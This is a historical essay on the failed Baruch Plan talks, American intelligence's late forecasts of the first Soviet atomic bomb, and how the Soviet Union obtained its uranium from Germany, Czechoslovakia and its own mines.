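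Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that put disarmament before controls. He proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons, under which countries would destroy their stocks within three months, and left most of the details of control for later. He also refused any weakening of the veto. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The American plan would open Soviet mines to foreigners while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would take away those bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was mining.

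Neither government changed its position much over the next six months. In July, less than a month after Baruch's speech, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini, which surely did not make its promises to give them up more convincing. On 30 December the Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A few days later, in a letter accepting Baruch's resignation, Truman called the vote a tribute to the proposal's fairness. The report, United Nations (1946), has a chapter on preventing the diversion of uranium and thorium from declared mines and mills. But the plan still needed Soviet agreement, and in March 1947 the Security Council sent the matter back to the Commission.

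### Did a long forecast make the terms harder?

In *The Winning Weapon* (1980), titled after a phrase in Baruch's speech, the historian Gregg Herken argues that American leaders put too much faith in the atomic secret and in their hold on uranium, and that this shaped the terms they offered. Wu similarly writes that American estimates of 5 to 25 years appear to have encouraged officials to think they could get international control on their own terms. Gordin claims more broadly that forecasts of a Soviet bomb were "a crucial driver of policy choices" throughout the American government, but he doesn't apply this specifically to Baruch's plan.

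The records of Baruch's delegation show that it was unwilling to bargain. On 22 August 1946 it met Groves and other officers in New York. According to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946), Baruch's deputy, John Hancock, said he had "no intention whatever" of compromising on the plan's basic principles. Baruch was interested in another plan only if it was stronger. Groves thought that if the Security Council did not agree unanimously, the alternative was "nothing at all". Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had never made a definite commitment to destroy its bombs.

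Failure would have looked less serious to someone who expected the monopoly to last until the 1960s. The timetable also depended on how long the monopoly lasted. Groves told the meeting that the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. If they had begun in January 1947, they would have ended in 1952 at the earliest. The monopoly would have lasted at least eight more years if Groves's Senate estimate was right, but if Szilard's was right, a Soviet Union that cheated could have had a bomb before the stages were over.

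But the notes contain no estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and nobody at the meeting gave a long monopoly as a reason for refusing to compromise. Baruch's team must have known what Groves thought, since Baruch said the team relied on Groves to keep it in touch with the Joint Chiefs. That makes Wu's inference plausible, but it doesn't show that the forecast led to the refusal.

There is even less sign that the delegation was counting on a uranium shortage. When Hancock asked about quotas for raw materials, Groves said that governments would be under tremendous pressure to search out every source and to mine low-grade deposits more efficiently. He thought someone might eventually extract uranium from the sea. He had been more reassuring in December 1945, when he wrote about poor Soviet ore.

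Baruch's military advisers also had a reason, independent of any forecast, to keep the bombs. When Baruch asked for advice that spring, Admiral William Leahy, the President's chief military adviser, replied that he wanted no limit on American bomb production until the wartime allies had ratified the peace treaties and inspection had proved effective. He wanted a majority of the Security Council to be able to punish violators, because he thought only fear of punishment would make countries obey. Meanwhile, demobilization had shrunk the American army to about 1.4 million by the end of June 1946, while the Soviet Union kept large forces. Wu quotes Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official who worked on arms control, as saying that by January 1947 Soviet acceptance of the American plan would have left the United States "naked".

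Vandenberg fits poorly with the claim that hard terms came from long forecasts. He expected a Soviet bomb in two years, and later in no more than five, yet Baruch named him as one of two senators who had been "most emphatic" about proceeding by stages. A short forecast could make a politician more cautious about giving anything away. The Joint Chiefs' paper fits the claim just as poorly. The Chiefs gave a forecast of up to twenty years and advised against hurrying, but they also wanted the United States to act before other countries had atomic weapons.

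The opposing view is that Stalin would have refused inspection on any terms, in which case the American forecasts made no difference to the outcome. Oppenheimer said something close to this on 5 April 1946, before Baruch had presented his changes, when he discussed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report with members of the delegation at Baruch's home. According to Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Oppenheimer thought the proposed system was "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system". He still wanted to make an honourable offer, to find out whether the Soviet government was willing to cooperate.

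He had good reason for doubt. The plan would have given foreign officials authority inside a secretive country that Germany had recently invaded, and Wu notes that those officials might have identified targets for an attack. The Soviet Union also had few reliable votes in the United Nations, so it could expect to lose many decisions in an international authority. It was already building a bomb, and Shamberg (2001) writes in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that the project became Stalin's top priority after Hiroshima. Soviet physicists started their first reactor the same month the Commission voted.

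None of this proves that Stalin would have rejected every possible agreement. The United States was also making bomb material during the talks, and a government that expects talks to fail will usually prepare for failure. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed letting the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bechhoefer thought American negotiators should have explored the offer, and Wu suggests that Baruch may have missed a chance to bargain. But Baruch resigned on 4 January 1947, so if the offer came later that year, his successors missed the chance. The proposal also fell well short of accepting international ownership of Soviet mines.

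The documents therefore support the opposing view more strongly on the mines and plants than on more limited inspection. Oppenheimer saw that even the milder version of the plan conflicted with the Soviet system. But the United States never offered a plan that kept both the veto and national ownership of the mines, so Stalin never had to say how much inspection he would accept if neither was at stake.

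## 1946 to 1949: American intelligence estimates built on uranium

On 31 October 1946, while the United Nations was still discussing the Baruch Plan, American intelligence made its first estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The estimate filled one paragraph of a general report on Soviet weapons by the Office of Reports and Estimates. This office, part of the forerunner of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), had the job of combining what all the American intelligence services knew into one judgment. It expected the Soviet Union to have a bomb ready for production between 1950 and 1953, and warned that its forecasts were "at best educated guesswork".

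*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) finds that the estimates became more precise but less accurate between then and the Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
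| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The first estimated range began only four months after the actual test. By July 1948 the analysts had settled on a single most probable date, almost four years too late. Steury's description fits that date better than the earliest possible one, which the analysts pushed to 1951 and then brought forward to mid-1950.

The July 1948 forecast went to President Truman in a CIA memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948). Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the agency's director, wrote that nothing learned since December required a change in the argument. Yet he brought the earliest date forward and, with little new evidence, gave a most probable date, which the CIA had said in December it could not estimate. His main news about Soviet progress was that the lack of it had seriously worried the "highest Soviet authority" in the summer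 of 1947.

Newspaper readers had heard a similar message. Houghton describes a November 1947 article in which Hanson Baldwin, the military editor of the *New York Times*, wrote that "we still have time" and reported that officials had reassessed Soviet prospects and become much less worried about the next few years.

### How the analysts got their dates

Many of the analysts were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project's Foreign Intelligence Section. They had hoped to follow the Soviet project through published papers, but Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly during the war. By March 1948 CIA officers abroad were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the Soviet Union. The analysts turned to what they thought they could measure from outside, such as industrial capacity and the supply of uranium.

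Henry Lowenhaupt's memoir *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* describes how army engineers shaped the methods of the section where he worked. Engineers planning a job first work out the shortest time it could take, then consider how far it is likely to slip. The forecasts of 1948 and 1949 likewise give an earliest date and a later, more probable one.

The analysts used the American timetable to estimate the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. In a report of 1 June 1947, they judged that the Soviet Union had made at most enough uranium metal for a very small pilot reactor like the Chicago pile of December 1942. The United States had tested a bomb about 31 months after starting that pile. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit".

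The analysts were almost exactly right about the interval between the first reactor and the first bomb test, but they counted from the wrong date. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor, F-1, on 25 December 1946. The Americans had taken 957 days from their first reactor to their first bomb test, and the Soviets took 978. If the analysts had known when F-1 started, they would have predicted a Soviet test in early August 1949 by applying the American timetable.

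Steury concludes that American experience "did not offer a valid timeline". In September 1945 about 300 scientists at Los Alamos had warned against using it as one, because other countries now knew that a bomb would work and could skip many of the experiments. Soviet spying and the published Smyth Report saved more time. But the Soviet Union was much poorer and had just fought a war on its own territory, so its advantages and disadvantages may have roughly cancelled out. The close match is probably partly luck. Even so, the timetable was a good guide to the earliest date, and the analysts' much larger error was adding three years to it.

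The memorandum to Truman does not explain those three years. Steury thinks they probably came from the analysts' belief that trade controls and the lack of foreign supplies would slow the project. Much of that belief concerned uranium. Like Groves in 1945, the analysts took their figures for Soviet ore from prewar geological surveys. By their standard, high-grade ore was at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet ore often had only 1 or 2 per cent. They thought this handicap outweighed any help from captured German scientists or spying. As late as July 1950, the CIA did not believe that Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project had helped at all.

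### Calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence against the ore figures came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer from the works told the Americans in Berlin that it had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. By mid-January other sources had confirmed the production and said the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, purified by distillation.

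Calcium can turn a uranium compound into metal. Uranium tetrafluoride, for example, has four atoms of fluorine for each atom of uranium, and calcium pulls the fluorine away:

UF₄ + 2Ca → U + 2CaF₂

Eighty tons of calcium can free 238 tons of uranium, so 30 tons of calcium could yield 89 tons of uranium if none were wasted. The analysts allowed for losses and estimated a yield of up to 60 tons.

They already knew that a German company, Auer, had used calcium to make uranium metal during the war. In March 1945 Groves had arranged for 612 American bombers to destroy its plant north of Berlin before the Red Army arrived. But Nikolaus Riehl, who had run the company's uranium work, went to the Soviet Union with his team. Adolf Krebs, a German scientist who had visited Riehl for a job interview and then fled to the West, said Riehl was producing uranium in quantity at Elektrostal, a town east of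 Moscow. A CIA source at Bitterfeld later supplied shipping papers for three railway wagons of calcium that left for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947.

The Americans and British also looked for a non-atomic explanation for Bitterfeld's distilled calcium. During the war Bitterfeld had sold about 5 tons of less pure calcium a month to makers of radio tubes, and larger amounts of calcium alloys for railway bearings. None of these customers needed distilled calcium. In the United States, manufacturers made only 3 to 5 tons a year for non-atomic uses. (Steury gives this as the country's whole output, but Lowenhaupt's figure excludes the atomic programme's purchases.) Late in 1947 an American laboratory tested samples from Bitterfeld and found them pure enough to make uranium for a reactor.

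At 60 tons a month, the Soviet Union would make 720 tons of uranium metal a year. The June 1947 report estimated that it had 514 tons of uranium oxide in stock, containing about 436 tons of uranium, and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. At that rate, the stock would last about seven months and the reserves about three more years.

The calcium orders suggested to the analysts that the Soviet Union was building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. But they wrote that "a project of this size cannot be supported by the estimated reserves". Either the Soviet Union had more uranium than they thought, or it had ordered more calcium than it could use. The analysts kept their ore estimates, doubted that the project was that large, and concluded that the programme was going badly.

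This view had some merit. A factory may produce less than its capacity, and a government may order chemicals years before it needs them. The uranium shipments that Western intelligence had found were also small. Lowenhaupt writes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that British intelligence learned of one ten-ton wagon of ore going from Jáchymov to Elektrostal every ten days. That is only 365 tons of ore a year, and the uranium in it would weigh less.

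But the Soviets ordering the calcium knew far more about their mines than anyone in Washington did, and their order was evidence of how much uranium they expected to have. Lowenhaupt calls it hubris that he and his colleagues never considered that the Soviets might be planning with full engineering information while the American ore figures were too low.

The ore figures were also much weaker evidence against an early bomb than the analysts seem to have thought. In 1949 they assumed that two large reactors would need a first load of about 200 tons of uranium, and that each ton would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. At the lower rate, the 436 tons they had already credited to the Soviet Union in June 1947 would yield about 87 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about 14 Nagasaki-size cores. A shortage of ore could limit how many bombs the Soviet Union built over ten years, but it was no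 reason to expect a long delay before the first. The Soviets still had to turn the oxide into metal, which was the purpose of the calcium.

The purity limits that Soviet buyers sent to the Bitterfeld works also held a clue to the date of the first Soviet reactor, F-1. In November 1946 the buyers sent limits based only on theory, and in February 1947 they replaced these with more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt later realised that they had done so because F-1 was now running. At the time, the analysts thought the Soviets had only taken measurements on a small model of a reactor, so they dated the start of the real one about six months too late.

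Other officials took the calcium seriously enough to try to contaminate it. In the spring of 1948 Eric Welsh, who ran British atomic intelligence, suggested adding boron, which absorbs neutrons and would stop a reactor made with the contaminated uranium. The Bitterfeld works tested each batch of calcium, so his agent there might have been caught if he used ordinary boron. The Americans supplied boron that was almost 90 per cent boron-10, the isotope that absorbs the neutrons, compared with 20 per cent in natural boron, so that a much smaller dose would work. But Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium that July, and the agent refused to add the larger dose needed to survive a later distillation. The Soviet test ended the plan before anyone had used the boron.

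### Export controls in 1946

Western governments did not set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) until late 1949. Steury writes that from April 1946 it restricted all equipment the Soviets might use to produce uranium, but that date is too early. Houghton repeats the 1946 date and counts Japan among the members, although Japan was under American occupation in 1946.

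The mistake probably comes from Lowenhaupt, who wrote in 1973 that "we in the U.S." had put vacuum pumps on the "COCOM" list in April 1946. The quotation marks around "COCOM" are his, and he was describing an American decision, which stopped an order by Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. In mid-1947 the American army command in Europe also stopped deliveries of vacuum pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone of Germany, where Bitterfeld needed both to distill calcium.

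The difference matters because in a March 1948 report the CIA assumed that export controls were working, and judged that a shortage of laboratory equipment had left Soviet atomic plants running close to capacity. At the time, the United States controlled its own exports and those from its zone of Germany, but the allies had no committee to coordinate a wider embargo. Despite the American controls, Amtorg's buyers obtained about $3 million worth of American goods that Lowenhaupt's colleagues later identified as apparently meant for the atomic programme, including the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste. Lowenhaupt was unsure whether the controls had slowed the Soviet programme at all, though he thought they had forced Soviet industry to make a wider range of its own equipment.

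### More ore, but the same date

By July 1948, after talking to geologists and reading further, CIA analysts had decided that their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves was too low. They raised their forecast of Soviet bombs but did not say that the extra uranium would let the Soviet Union build its first one sooner. In the CIA memorandum, Hillenkoetter told Truman that the Soviet Union would have at most 20 bombs in 1955 if it finished its first in 1953, and at most 50 if it finished its first in 1950.

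Later that month, the British Joint Intelligence Committee forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, about 16 months too late but much closer than the American forecast of mid-1953. Like the Americans, the committee based its forecast mainly on the supply of uranium. Its agreement on this point does little to confirm the American view, because the two countries shared much of their evidence. By 1949 they were jointly estimating the rate of Soviet mining and the size of the ore stock.

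Their joint figures went into the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), dated 1 July. The committee brought together the CIA, the armed services, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department explained the estimate in a covering note. He thought it was the first to support earlier educated guesses with reliable intelligence. The table gives the uranium figures from his note, with Soviet domestic output calculated by subtraction.

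| What the committee estimated | Tons |
|---|---|
| Uranium oxide accumulated by July 1949 | 1,325 probable, 2,150 at most |
| Uranium oxide produced each year | 570 to 850 |
| From Saxony, in East Germany | 250 to 400 |
| From Czechoslovakia | 200 to 250 |
| From the Soviet Union itself | 100 to 150 |
| Total uranium metal available by 1957 | About 2,500 |

Poland and Bulgaria supplied the small remainder of the yearly output.

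By the lower estimate, the stock contained about 1,120 tons of uranium, more than seven times what the first Soviet production reactor used. Lowenhaupt recalls that the calcium again suggested more uranium than the ore did: the Soviets had by then received 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the analysts thought the Soviets probably had ore for 850 tons and possibly for 1,320. The analysts based their estimate on the ore and assumed one large reactor instead of two.

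The total for 1957 depended heavily on Saxony. The committee believed that the Soviets were "hurriedly cleaning out" the deposits there and would exhaust them in about a year, and that the Czech mines would last until 1955 to 1957. The pace of mining was poor evidence of how much was left, because a government in a hurry would mine quickly whether a deposit was large or small. If Saxony had kept producing 400 tons of oxide a year until mid-1957, the six or seven extra years of mining would have nearly doubled the committee's total.

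Arneson wrote that the Soviets might get more plutonium from each ton of uranium by leaving it in the reactor longer, at some extra risk. The committee assumed the Soviets would get twice as much per ton as the Americans had so far. If they did not, Arneson wrote, their largest possible stockpile in 1957 might be only half as big.

### Heavy water or graphite

When estimating the date of the first Soviet bomb, the committee worried more about the reactor's moderator, which could be heavy water or graphite. Arneson said there was "definite proof" of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water. He thought that if the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, a shortage of heavy water would prevent them from having enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951.

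A graphite reactor would remove that limit. Arneson wrote that nobody had heard even a poor rumour of the Soviets making or buying graphite pure enough for a reactor, but that he could not rule it out. The earliest date stayed at mid-1950, partly because of evidence that the Soviets had finished a chemical plant apparently suited to extracting plutonium. He cautioned that they might have built it before they had any plutonium to extract.

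The lack of rumours about graphite was weak evidence because much of the Americans' information came from Germans, including engineers at Bitterfeld and people who had crossed the border. Western intelligence also intercepted letters that German scientists in the Soviet Union sent home. German scientists were working on heavy water there, as Krebs had reported, but a Soviet factory that made graphite without German help could easily have escaped notice.

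The purity of the calcium was a better clue. The Soviet limits allowed less than one part per million of boron or cadmium, which absorb neutrons. A graphite reactor needs uranium that pure, while a heavy-water reactor can tolerate much more contamination. Lowenhaupt later thought it odd that nobody had concluded that the first reactor must use graphite. He supposed the analysts had again followed the American example, because the United States used its very pure uranium in both a heavy-water research reactor and the graphite reactors at Hanford. The purity therefore did not prove that the first Soviet production reactor would use graphite, as it did, but it should have cast doubt on the mid-1951 date.

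In the report of 24 August, five days before the test, CIA analysts wrote that the Soviets were developing "various means" of using low-grade ore. The analysts said they could not estimate on what scale, and they left the forecast unchanged.

### After the test

Hillenkoetter set up a Nuclear Intelligence Panel to find out why the CIA had given mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. On 29 September Willard Machle, the CIA's assistant director for scientific intelligence, sent him a memorandum about the agency's "almost total failure" to predict the bomb. Machle singled out the estimates of Soviet ore, which he said rested entirely on "geologic reasoning".

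Steury takes Machle to mean that the analysts had failed, not the collection of intelligence. But according to Houghton's summary of the same memorandum, Machle also complained that the CIA's covert branch had collected too little scientific intelligence and that excessive secrecy had kept useful material from his staff. He had an obvious interest in blaming others, since his own Office of Scientific Intelligence appears to have issued the August report. More spying inside the Soviet Union would certainly have helped, but the calcium reports had been available for more than two years, and the analysts had used them.

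In June 1947 the analysts openly discussed the calcium and then trusted the geology instead, which also counts against Burr's claim, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, that the Office of Reports and Estimates failed to consider it. Burr and Steury are more convincing when they say that the office paid too little attention to atomic energy. It wrote about 80 estimates from 1946 to 1949, none of them only about atomic energy, and in 1948 the Berlin blockade and the Italian election took up much of its time. That may help explain why nobody went back to the ore figures sooner. Steury also suggests that analysts trained as scientists were more comfortable with geological data than with reports from agents, even though the Bitterfeld agents supplied production figures and chemical samples.

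The ore estimates rose greatly over the next few years. The CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954) estimated that 10,000 to 15,000 tons of uranium metal were available from East German ore alone by the end of 1953, four to six times what the joint committee had expected from every source by 1957. An equal amount, it added, might have come from the Soviet Union and its other satellites. Most of the satellites' ore probably contained between 0.03 and 0.3 per cent oxide, making it far poorer than the ore that had seemed such a handicap in the 1940s, and the analysts could explain the output only by "a vast amount of hand sorting". According to *The Soviet Nuclear Program*, a summary of a later American estimate, the Soviet Union had probably obtained about 130,000 metric tons of recoverable uranium by the end of 1960, more than it needed for bomb material.

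## 1945 to 1949: where the Soviet Union got its uranium

In the spring of 1945 the Soviet Union was short of uranium. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who directed its atomic project, reported that his Moscow institute, Laboratory No. 2, had only seven tons of uranium oxide by May (Oleynikov 2000, *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*), which contains about six tons of uranium. The research reactor F-1 would need 46 tons of uranium, and the first production reactor, "A", another 150. Soviet metallurgists had made their first kilogram of uranium metal only in autumn 1944.

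Neglect had caused part of the shortage. Soviet geologists had known about the Taboshar deposit, in what is now Tajikistan, since 1927, but Mellor writes that the mine closed two years later because the ore was too poor to be worth the expense. It reopened in 1934, though the government still showed little interest. A commission of the Academy of Sciences had 1.5 tons of uranium by the end of 1940, and the German invasion stopped its work in June 1941. The government ordered uranium mining to resume in November 1942, but large searches in 1943 and 1944 found no new deposits. Chernyshev puts Soviet production in 1944 at two tons.

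The Soviet Union also got a little uranium from the United States. In 1943 it obtained 10 kilograms of metal and about 300 kilograms of oxide and nitrate under Lend-Lease, the wartime aid programme. American officials turned the order down at first, but Groves had them approve it because he thought a refusal would show that uranium mattered to the Americans, and he hoped to track the shipment to the Soviet laboratory.

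Mellor's much larger figure for the Soviet stock in the spring of 1945, 430 tons, is the weight of the ore. At the average grade of Central Asian ore in 1946, that much ore would have contained about 300 kilograms of uranium.

### Uranium from defeated Germany

In March 1945 Lavrenty Beria, head of the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, proposed sending teams into Germany to look for atomic technology and the people who had developed it. About 40 Soviet atomic scientists eventually went. Laboratory No. 2 had fewer than a hundred staff, so Oleynikov thinks its research must have almost stopped for two months.

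One team found about 340 kilograms of uranium metal in Vienna. Another found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide at the Auer company's bombed plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, along with technical specifications and descriptions of how Auer made the oxide.

The physicists Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin had apparently not heard about Oranienburg when they began their own search. At a Berlin factory that had made gas masks, they found records of a company called Rohes, which had shipped several hundred tons of uranium to an unknown destination. Soviet counterintelligence arrested a Rohes manager, who said after a night of interrogation that the uranium was in a town called Neustadt. Germany had about 20 towns with that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. Khariton and Kikoin visited nine without success. In the tenth, Neustadt-Glewe, they found the uranium in barrels in a tannery's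 warehouse, next to the lead the tannery used on its hides. They sent more than 100 tons of oxide to Moscow.

Kurchatov wrote in 1946 that the teams had brought back 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds. The two large finds in Oleynikov's account total only a little over 200 tons, so the rest may have come from smaller stores. Chernyshev adds 35 tons of uranium metal and estimates that the German material could yield 150 to 200 tons of metal. Three hundred tons of pure oxide would contain about 254 tons of uranium, so his estimate seems to allow for impurities and losses.

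Even 150 tons, the bottom of Chernyshev's range, was more than the 100 tons that Groves, in his letter of December 1945, called the minimum for an atomic project. But F-1 and reactor "A" together needed 196 tons, and 150 tons would have covered about three quarters of that. The German uranium was enough to start both reactors only if the amount was at the top of the range, although Oleynikov considers it "safe to conclude" that it was enough.

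Some of the Soviet Union's uranium had originally come from the Belgian Congo. Germany took Congolese ore when it occupied Belgium, and Ichikawa (2021), in *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days*, writes that German factories had used this ore to make the 100 tons of oxide that Kikoin's group found. The Combined Development Trust had secured the Congo's future output, but it could not control ore that had left Africa before the Trust existed. Groves knew about Auer's plant but made no allowance for captured German stocks in his letter.

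The oxide was of little use until the Soviets could turn it into pure metal. Soviet teams dismantled Auer's equipment and sent it east, along with Nikolaus Riehl, who had grown up speaking Russian in St. Petersburg. He helped develop the process for making the metal at Plant No. 12 in Elektrostal, a former ammunition factory with about 4,500 workers, and Chernyshev calls his contribution "outstanding".

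### Poor ore and forced labour

The main Soviet mining enterprise was Combine No. 6, which ran Taboshar and other mines in Central Asia. At first the miners worked almost entirely by hand and moved the ore on donkeys and camels. In December 1946 the combine's ore averaged 0.07 per cent uranium, and ore from two new mines in Ukraine contained 0.05 per cent. American analysts had called Soviet ore poor because they thought it often contained only 1 or 2 per cent.

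Ichikawa reports that Combine No. 6 mined 18,000 tons of ore in 1946 and recovered seven tons of uranium from it. Soviet mills extracted about 56 per cent of the uranium in their ore, and the rest went out with the waste. The figures fit together:

18,000 tons × 0.0007 × 0.56 ≈ 7 tons

The Soviet government spent 196 million roubles building and running Combine No. 6 that year, or 28,000 roubles for each kilogram of uranium. The per-kilogram figure overstates the uranium's cost, because the money also paid for mines and mills that would keep producing for years. But Saxon uranium cost only 395 to 450 roubles a kilogram in 1951, and no ordinary mining company would have paid 196 million roubles for seven tons. In the first quarter of 1946, Combine No. 6 received 12 million roubles, while the complex being built in the Urals to make plutonium received 10 million.

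Beria's NKVD had taken over the uranium mines in 1944 and put prisoners from its labour camps to work in them. Staff at Combine No. 6 grew from about 9,900 in April 1947 to 21,100 in October 1949. The government also sent out 90 survey parties in 1945 and paid for many more over the next two years. The parties found uranium in iron mines in Ukraine.

By January 1947 the surveys had raised the estimate of Soviet uranium reserves to about 1,400 tons. American analysts assumed 2,200 tons six months later, though their figure may have included ore outside the Soviet Union. They may therefore have been close on how much ore geologists had found by then, but they mistakenly treated that amount as a limit on how much the Soviet Union could get.

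### Jáchymov and Saxony

The ore at Jáchymov, in Czechoslovakia, contained about 0.14 per cent uranium in 1946, twice as much as the Central Asian ore. Under the secret treaty of November 1945, the Soviet Union would buy all of it at the cost of production plus a normal profit. Zeman thinks the Soviets may have modelled the treaty on the Trust's agreement with Belgium, which Stalin knew about from his spies. A joint commission supervised the mines, and the technical director was a Soviet official.

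The mines had trouble finding workers because Czechoslovakia was expelling its German population. The Soviet Union sent German prisoners of war, who made up 3,563 of the 7,966 workers at Jáchymov in 1948. Even with the prisoners, a local party official reported in September 1947 that the mines had produced only 60 per cent of the previous month's target. After the Communists took power in February 1948, the Czechoslovak government decided to send convicts too. The first 209 arrived in March 1949, and by January 1950 there were 3,980, about two fifths of them political prisoners. The convicts came too late to mine uranium for the first Soviet bomb, since reactor "A" had received its uranium in 1948.

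Saxony, just across the border, became much more important. Soviet officials began looking for uranium there in September 1945, and miners extracted the first tons the following April. In 1947 the Soviet occupation authorities founded the company Wismut to run the mines, which they had taken as war reparations. Zeman suggests that the Soviets preferred to mine in Saxony because the Red Army was in charge there, whereas in Czechoslovakia they had to deal with a coalition government.

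Wismut's account of this period, *The wild years*, acknowledges poor working conditions and the "destructive exploitation of resources". The company's workforce peaked at about 200,000 in 1950 and 1951. Ichikawa cites a Soviet doctor, Angelina Guskova, who found that 80 per cent of the miners' silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust, began between 1949 and 1951, when managers were raising output at the expense of safety.

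Soviet officials also underestimated the Saxon deposits. One of their early estimates put East Germany's reserves at 1,600 tons of uranium. By the time the mines closed in 1990, they had produced 216,350 tons, according to Wismut's *State within the GDR state*.

The table gives yearly production where a figure exists. All quantities are in tons of uranium, though some may refer to uranium in ore and others to uranium recovered from it.

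| Source of the uranium | Year | Tons | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet mines | 1944 | 2 | Chernyshev |
| Soviet mines | 1945 | 7 | Chernyshev |
| Central Asia | 1946 | 7 | Ichikawa |
| Ukraine and the North Caucasus | 1946 | 13.4 | Ichikawa |
| Saxony | 1946 | 17.2 | Wismut |
| Czechoslovakia | 1946 | 14.5 | Ichikawa |
| All sources | 1946 | 100.8, of which 62 foreign | Ichikawa |
| Czechoslovakia | 1949 | 84.1 | Ichikawa |

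The four regional figures for 1946 add up to 52 tons, about half the total. Milling losses may explain the Soviet part of the difference. The total includes 38.8 tons from Soviet mines. If that was uranium still in the ore, the mills would have recovered about 22 tons, close to the 20.4 tons in the table. Some of the missing foreign uranium may have come from Bulgaria, where the Soviet Union had taken over a mine in 1945.

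The Czechoslovak figures also need caution. Ichikawa gives 102 tons for all deliveries up to the end of 1949. Subtracting the deliveries of 1946 and 1949 leaves less than four tons for 1947 and 1948 together, which is hard to believe when the mines had almost 8,000 workers.

Most of the Soviet Union's uranium came from abroad. Chernyshev estimates that Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied about 73 per cent of the natural uranium it had accumulated by 1949. Mellor notes that the Soviet Union found no rich, secure deposit of its own until 1963. Groves was therefore right that Soviet ore was poor, but the Red Army had occupied areas with better deposits just outside the country.

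### From uranium to the first bomb

Reactor "A", at a new complex in the Urals, started on 19 June 1948, about 18 months after F-1, and reached its full power of 100 megawatts three days later. Wismut says the first Soviet bomb used uranium from the Ore Mountains, the range that includes its Saxon mines, but probably only part of the fuel came from there. The captured German stock left after F-1 was filled could still supply roughly 100 to 150 of the 150 tons that "A" needed.

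By Smyth's rule, such a reactor could make a bomb's worth of plutonium in one to three months. A calculation from the heat of fission narrows that range. Splitting about one gram of uranium-235 releases one megawatt of heat for a day, so a 100-megawatt reactor splits about 100 grams a day. For each nucleus that splits, uranium-238 captures slightly less than one neutron, so the reactor makes perhaps 80 to 90 grams of plutonium a day. At that rate, it would make enough for a Nagasaki-size core in 70 to 80 days.

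The Soviet Union needed much longer than that to finish a core. Workers at the chemical plant received the first irradiated uranium on 22 December 1948, six months after "A" reached full power. They passed the first plutonium to the metallurgists in February 1949, who finished the two halves of the core in August. The Soviet Union tested the bomb on 29 August at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Hundreds of workers at the complex received high doses of radiation, and Chernyshev writes that half of them were girls and young women.

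If the "A" reactor had run at full power without stopping, it would have made 45 to 50 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1949, but the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms. Some plutonium must still have been inside the fuel, and the reactor and the chemical plant probably had breakdowns and losses. More uranium would not have fixed these problems, so the ore shortage probably did little to delay the test once "A" was running.

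### How much time the shortage cost

Before June 1948 the shortage could have mattered a good deal. Kurchatov thought the German uranium saved the project one year, according to Oleynikov, while Chernyshev reports him as saying that 100 tons of it cut the time needed to start the reactor by "several years". Both versions come from Khariton's recollection of what Kurchatov told him, so they are not independent. They may also refer to different things, since a delay to the first reactor doesn't have to delay the bomb by the same amount.

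The 1946 figures allow a rough check. Suppose the Soviet teams had found nothing in Germany, and the country had started 1946 with six tons of uranium and obtained 100.8 tons every year. It would have had the 196 tons for both reactors by November 1947, seven months before "A" started. If the 100.8 tons was the uranium contained in the ore, and the mills recovered only 56 per cent of it, the country would not have had the 196 tons until May 1949, and "A" would have started about 11 months late.

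Mining grew rapidly after 1946, which would have shortened the wait. But the foreign uranium counted in 1946 may include some of the captured stock, and making the metal would have added months. Engineers at Plant No. 12 also learned to make pure metal using German oxide, and without it they might have started learning later. Given these uncertainties, a delay of about a year is plausible.

A delay of several years is more plausible if the Soviet Union had also lost the foreign mines. Soviet mines alone, at 38.8 tons a year, would not have produced enough uranium for both reactors until late 1950, even with no losses in the mills. That would have delayed the "A" reactor by nearly two and a half years. The Soviet Union would no doubt have opened its own mines faster, but Combine No. 6 was already spending heavily to produce very little uranium.

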